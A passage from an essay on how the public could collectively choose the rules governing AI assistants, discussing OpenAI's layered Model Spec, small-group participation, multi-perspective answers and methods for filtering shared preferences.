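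OpenAI already uses a version of this design. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes customization within guardrails that reduce the risk of real harm. OpenAI's survey report also says that public input is less likely to change rules higher up the hierarchy, especially those for the whole platform. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that most need to be chosen collectively, because users cannot adjust them for themselves. OpenAI has a reason for caution, since people who judge single responses may not consider risks such as mass political manipulation.

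On the group layer, *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews ten public-input projects funded by OpenAI and argues for smaller forms of participation, perhaps organized outside the technology industry. A school that sets its own rules, for example, can discuss cases its members know. But the school's minority still has to live with the result, and somebody has to decide whose rules apply to a person who belongs to two groups.

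*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) offers a way to leave some questions open, by having the model represent a range of perspectives in its answer rather than settle on one view before release. This suits a question about tax policy, but not a request that the assistant must either accept or refuse.

The shared layer still has to cover defaults and answers that affect other people. Hard cases include how far an assistant may go in persuading voters, and when it should break a user's confidence to protect another person. People must also agree on which rules belong in which layer. For example, a user who wants graphic content may consider it a personal choice, while a parent may want a rule for everyone.

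Few of the trials tested how to settle such conflicts. Huang and colleagues kept statements that both opinion groups supported, OpenAI focused on preferences that the crowd shared, and the short version of CoVal removed incompatible criteria. These filters help find rules that most people already accept. With only 32 combinations left, communication is no longer much of an obstacle to choosing among the disputed rules, but people still have to decide how much weight to give a minority that cares far more than the majority.
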